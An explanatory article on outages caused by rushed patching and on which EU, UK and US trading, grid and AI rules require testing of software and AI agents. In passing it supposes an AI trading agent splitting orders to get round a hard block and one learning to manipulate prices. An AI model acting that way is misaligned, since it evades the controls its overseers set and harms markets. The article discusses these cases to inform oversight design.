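AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people did, and each fix is another change that can break something. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), reported in November that rushing to patch these flaws can lead to glitches. The story followed a series of outages, including one in Microsoft's email service and a network fault that grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours.

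The organisations' public explanations differ:

| Organisation | Explanation given in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in an earlier network fix, combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A newly installed router that flooded the air traffic control network |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| Apple | An internal update |
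| National Security Agency (NSA) | A security patch, according to the director of national intelligence |

Officials have linked only the NSA's outage to urgent patching. According to HeadTopics in *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted properly after fixes for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the PHP flaws. The government said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage.

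These explanations are too brief to show which tests the changes had passed, and Microsoft's report was preliminary. If its account is correct, the outage shows how staged rollout can miss a fault. Microsoft had begun to release the network fix in the summer, but the failure came only months later, when traffic rose while capacity was low. A simulation that combined the two conditions might have found the defect.

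More fixes will probably cause more outages, even if each fix is as reliable as before. Microsoft's November security release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Suppose each fix independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an outage at a particular company. The chance of at least one outage is then about 0.6% with 63 fixes and 12% with 1,235.

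Delaying a patch is also risky, because attackers may begin to exploit some flaws within days. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unpatched flaw has a 0.5% chance each day of leading to a break-in that costs £2 million. Each day of delay then costs £10,000 on average. The patch has a 1% chance of causing a £1 million outage, so its average cost is also £10,000.

| Check before release | Outages prevented | Average saving | Average cost of the delay |
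|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | £0 | £0 |
| Ten-minute emulation | Half | £5,000 | about £70 |
| One week of full testing | Nine in ten | £9,000 | £70,000 |

With these figures, the company should run the ten-minute check even on an urgent patch, but should not wait for the week of testing. It could then install the patch on a few machines, watch them for an hour and, if they still work, install it on the rest. The extra hour of exposure would cost about £400.

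## What do financial and infrastructure rules require to be tested?

The main EU, UK and US rules on trading, power grids and AI require many tests, but they do not require a company to simulate each AI action before it runs. Trading firms must test a program before release and check every order against fixed limits. Grid operators must simulate possible failures at set intervals, rather than before each switching action.

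### Trading programs in the EU

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out detailed testing duties for investment firms that use algorithmic trading. In EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Trading still counts as algorithmic if a person approves the order, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. RTS 6 therefore applies to the agent that sells a million shares in small orders, even if a person approves each one. It does not apply to an agent that only suggests trades, unless an algorithm carries them out.

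Before a firm releases or substantially updates a trading program, it must:

1. test that the program does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets;
2. run these tests in an environment separate from live trading;
3. check that the program exchanges orders and data correctly with the exchange;
4. get approval from a person whom senior management has chosen for this;
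5. set limits on the program's orders and positions, and on how many securities and exchanges it trades.

The limits in step 5 work like a staged rollout, because the firm is supposed to start with cautious limits and watch the program closely.

RTS 6 does not specify a type of simulator, so a firm could rely on a replay of a past crash in step 1. The replay would not show any further fall in prices caused by the agent's own sales.

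### Capacity tests and behaviour tests

Once a year, firms must also test their systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If a firm's peaks were 3 million messages and 40 million shares in a day, it must test with 6 million messages and 80 million shares.

This capacity test shows whether the system can keep up, but not whether its orders make sense. Knight's faulty server, for example, had more than enough capacity.

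The required level also depends on how busy the past six months were. After a quiet half-year, a crisis could triple the peak volume to 120 million shares, well above the 80 million that the firm tested. A cautious firm could base the test on its highest volume on record instead.

For tests of behaviour, RTS 6 sets no minimum number of scenarios and no maximum probability of harm, so one firm might approve its program after ten scenarios and another after ten thousand.

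### When a learning system needs a new test

Firms must test again after a material change, but RTS 6 does not mention AI or define when a learning system has changed. ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 helps with this. The briefing followed a review of order controls that began after the 2022 Nordic flash crash, which a mistaken Citigroup order set off.

ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter a program's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. It lists changes after which firms should consider retesting, including retraining or modifying a machine-learning component, adding a new data feed, entering a new market and changing the program's risk limits.

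ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an agent updates itself every night, and each update makes its average order 0.5% larger. After 60 updates, its average order is about 35% larger. A firm can catch this by comparing the agent with the last tested version rather than with the previous night's version.

In the UK, the PRA expects the banks and large investment firms it supervises to have each variation of a trading algorithm, such as a regional version, tested and approved separately. A strict reading could require a new test after every nightly update, but the PRA's regional example suggests it meant deliberate variants.

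The PRA also expects people who did not help develop the code to test it, and expects the test documents to list material differences between the test and live environments. This list can only include the parts of the reality gap that someone has noticed, so the firm still needs to compare its predictions with live results.

### What UK trading firms do

The UK kept the RTS 6 testing rules after it left the EU, and they now appear in the FCA Handbook's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017). The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money apply these rules.

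Some of the ten firms simulated invented scenarios, others simulated past periods of market stress, and others combined the two. The best firms added new periods of stress to their test data soon after they occurred, and some ran simulations often, not only before a release. At other firms, the simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company's simulations.

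The firms did better on order limits, and all ten had adequate controls that applied before orders reached the market. They generally released new algorithms slowly, some with small pilot trades. Some firms looked for misconduct mainly in records of past trades and less in testing. A firm that does this might not discover until after release that its agent has learned to manipulate prices.

The FCA based its review on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings, so the review provides more evidence about the firms' procedures than about how well their simulators predict live trading. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required attestations (formal confirmations) from two firms to make sure they made progress.

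### Limits on every order

Of the rules in RTS 6, those for live orders come closest to requiring a check on each action. Before an order reaches the exchange, the firm must compare it with limits on price, value and volume. The firm must also limit the number of messages it sends, and switch off any strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times and keep it off until a member of staff switches it back on.

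These are hard limits rather than simulations, but firms must adjust their market-risk limits as prices and liquidity change the impact of their orders. They could use the square-root law to do this. With Y = 1 and an impact limit of 0.5%, the largest permitted sale would be 625,000 shares on the normal day and about 35,000 on the turbulent one.

ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks, which are mandatory, and soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can override. It recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a warning, such as re-entering the order. Traders must not bypass a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. A firm should apply the same rule to an AI agent, which may try smaller orders simply because a larger one failed.

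The US market access rule, which the SEC relied on in its case against Knight, also requires limits on orders. *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block apparently erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies these thresholds to the total for each customer and for the broker, so splitting an order should not get around them.

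Brokers must review these controls at least once a year. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, criticises firms that do not record which systems and thresholds they reviewed.

Another US rule, Regulation SCI, covers systems that the market depends on. According to the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal rules, it requires capacity planning, periodic capacity stress tests and a programme to keep testing methods up to date. It applies to self-regulatory organisations, such as stock exchanges, and to certain other trading and data systems. It does not cover an ordinary investment firm that uses an AI agent.

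### Simulation duties for power grids

Grid operators have more explicit duties to simulate failures. In the US and much of Canada, they follow standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its planning standard, TPL-001, requires a yearly assessment of how the future grid would cope with specified failures. These include the loss of single elements, as in the N-1 test, and certain combinations of failures.

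Planners must also repeat their failure studies under changed assumptions, for example about demand. If the grid does not meet the standard, they need a plan to correct it, such as building a new line. For extreme events that cause a cascade, they only have to evaluate ways to reduce the risk.

For daily operation, other NERC standards require operators to analyse the next day's plans and, at least every 30 minutes, to assess the current grid and what would happen after possible failures. An AI agent could switch ten lines between two assessments. The standard would then require a check of the combined result, but not of each step before the agent took it.

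In the EU, Regulation 2017/1485 requires grid operators to analyse possible failures a day ahead, during the day and close to real time. They must also assess the grid's dynamic stability at least once a year. If a corrective action affects other operators, all the operators involved must assess its effects together. These rules come close to requiring a check on each action, but operators do not have to meet the N-1 test during a series of switching steps.

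Spain's grid operator had a legal duty to simulate failures before the Iberian blackout of April 2025, so such a duty does not ensure that the simulations include the right failures.

### Resilience tests and the EU's AI Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to test the computer systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The testers can be employees or outsiders but must be independent. Certain important firms must also have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. These tests can show that a trading system survives a break-in or a server failure, but they can't show that the next order it places is safe.

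The AI Act comes closer to requiring tests of an AI system's behaviour. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must test such a system before use against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. This resembles the acceptance rule for a simulation gate, except that the Act lets the provider choose the thresholds. For infrastructure, the provider can also carry out the required assessment without an outside body.

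"Safety component" has a fairly narrow meaning. An AI system that protects people or equipment from harm can qualify, but an agent that moves website traffic to reduce errors may not. AI trading is not on the EU's high-risk list, although ESMA notes that the EU reviews the list every year.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

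In December 2025, cyber-security agencies from the US, Australia, the UK and other countries published joint, non-binding principles for AI in industrial control systems, such as those in power stations and water plants. The agencies advise operators to test AI before they rely on it, keep people responsible for its decisions and make sure that the plant can fail safely.

### Who judges the tests, and what happens after a failure

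| Rule | What the company must test | When | Who judges the result | Does a failure block release or action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, behaviour | Trading programs | Before release and after material changes | A person chosen by the firm's senior management | In effect, because the program has to meet the criteria |
| RTS 6, capacity | Systems at twice the six-month peak | Yearly | The firm's risk managers, auditors and senior management | No, but the firm must fix the problem |
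| PRA expectations | Algorithms and risk controls | Before release, then periodically | Testers independent of the developers, with sign-off from control staff | Possibly, since the firm may ban or limit the algorithm |
| US market access rule | Orders against limits, without simulation | Before each order | An automatic control | Yes, for that order |
| Regulation SCI | Capacity of market systems | Periodically | The exchange or other operator | Not automatically |
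| NERC planning | Future grid after failures | Yearly | The grid planner | No, but the planner needs a corrective plan |
| NERC operation | Current grid after failures | At least every 30 minutes | The grid operator | No, but the operator must act if the grid is outside its limits |
| EU grid regulation | Forecast and current grid after failures | From a day ahead to close to real time | The grid operator | No, but the operator must prepare corrective actions |
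| EU financial resilience rules | Critical computer systems | At least yearly | Independent testers | No, but the firm must fix the weakness |
| AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Before use | Usually the provider, for infrastructure | Yes, if the system does not meet the Act's requirements |

In most of these cases, the firm judges its own test, and the regulator may review the records later. The firm also chooses the simulator and most of the scenarios. A firm that wants to release an agent quickly could choose mild scenarios and still have complete records. Independent testers make this harder, but the firm pays them too.

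A company can still use a simulation gate to help meet these duties. It could use the gate's records to show a regulator which scenarios an agent passed, and a refused order would never reach the market. But the gate does not replace the mandatory limits, so a trading firm in the EU must still apply them to orders the simulator has approved.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough for AI agents?

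A technology-neutral rule sets out what a company must achieve or prevent, whatever technology it uses. RTS 6, for example, covers AI agents without naming them. The main argument for this approach is that a badly timed sale does the same damage whether a language model or a person chose it. Knight and Citigroup caused severe disruption without AI agents, so a rule that covered only AI would have missed both.

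Neutral rules also last longer. A testing rule written around the language models of 2023 would probably not fit the agents of 2026. Rathi (2026), as head of the FCA, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation.

UK regulators have largely kept to this approach. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes its 2023 principles for managing banks' models as technology-agnostic, although they include factors relevant to AI. Legal 500 reports that the FCA is not currently asking for new powers over AI. The FCA's October good-practice guidance creates no new expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

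Breeden was less sure in her June speech. She said regulators must keep asking whether technology-agnostic rules are sufficient, because nobody designed them with autonomous agents in mind. She said agents may need more sophisticated governance and accountability, but she did not propose a duty to simulate each action.

Her doubt seems justified, because RTS 6 is technology-neutral but written for software that changes only through updates, which a person can approve first. An AI agent can behave differently without any update, for example because it has read a misleading news story or saved notes from earlier work. ESMA's broad definition of a material change might cover the saved notes, but the firm may not know that they have changed the agent's behaviour.

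Regulators could fix this without a special rule for AI by requiring a new test whenever a program's live behaviour leaves the range the firm tested. If the firm tested an agent with orders of up to 5,000 shares, for example, its first order for 8,000 would trigger a block and a retest. The same rule would work for an older program with a fault.

Testing each agent separately would not cover harm from many firms acting together, because each agent could stay within its tested range while all of them sold at once. In April, the Bank of England said it was running simulations that would look at this kind of herding, and rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By November, according to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee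 wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence.

The FCA expects individual firms to understand how much autonomy their AI systems have and which controls they need in real time and under stress, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A simulation gate could provide some evidence of that understanding, but the FCA does not require one.

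The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. If firms have to report the harmful actions a gate stopped as well as those it missed, regulators could begin to measure how often gates work, which may help settle how much testing agents need.
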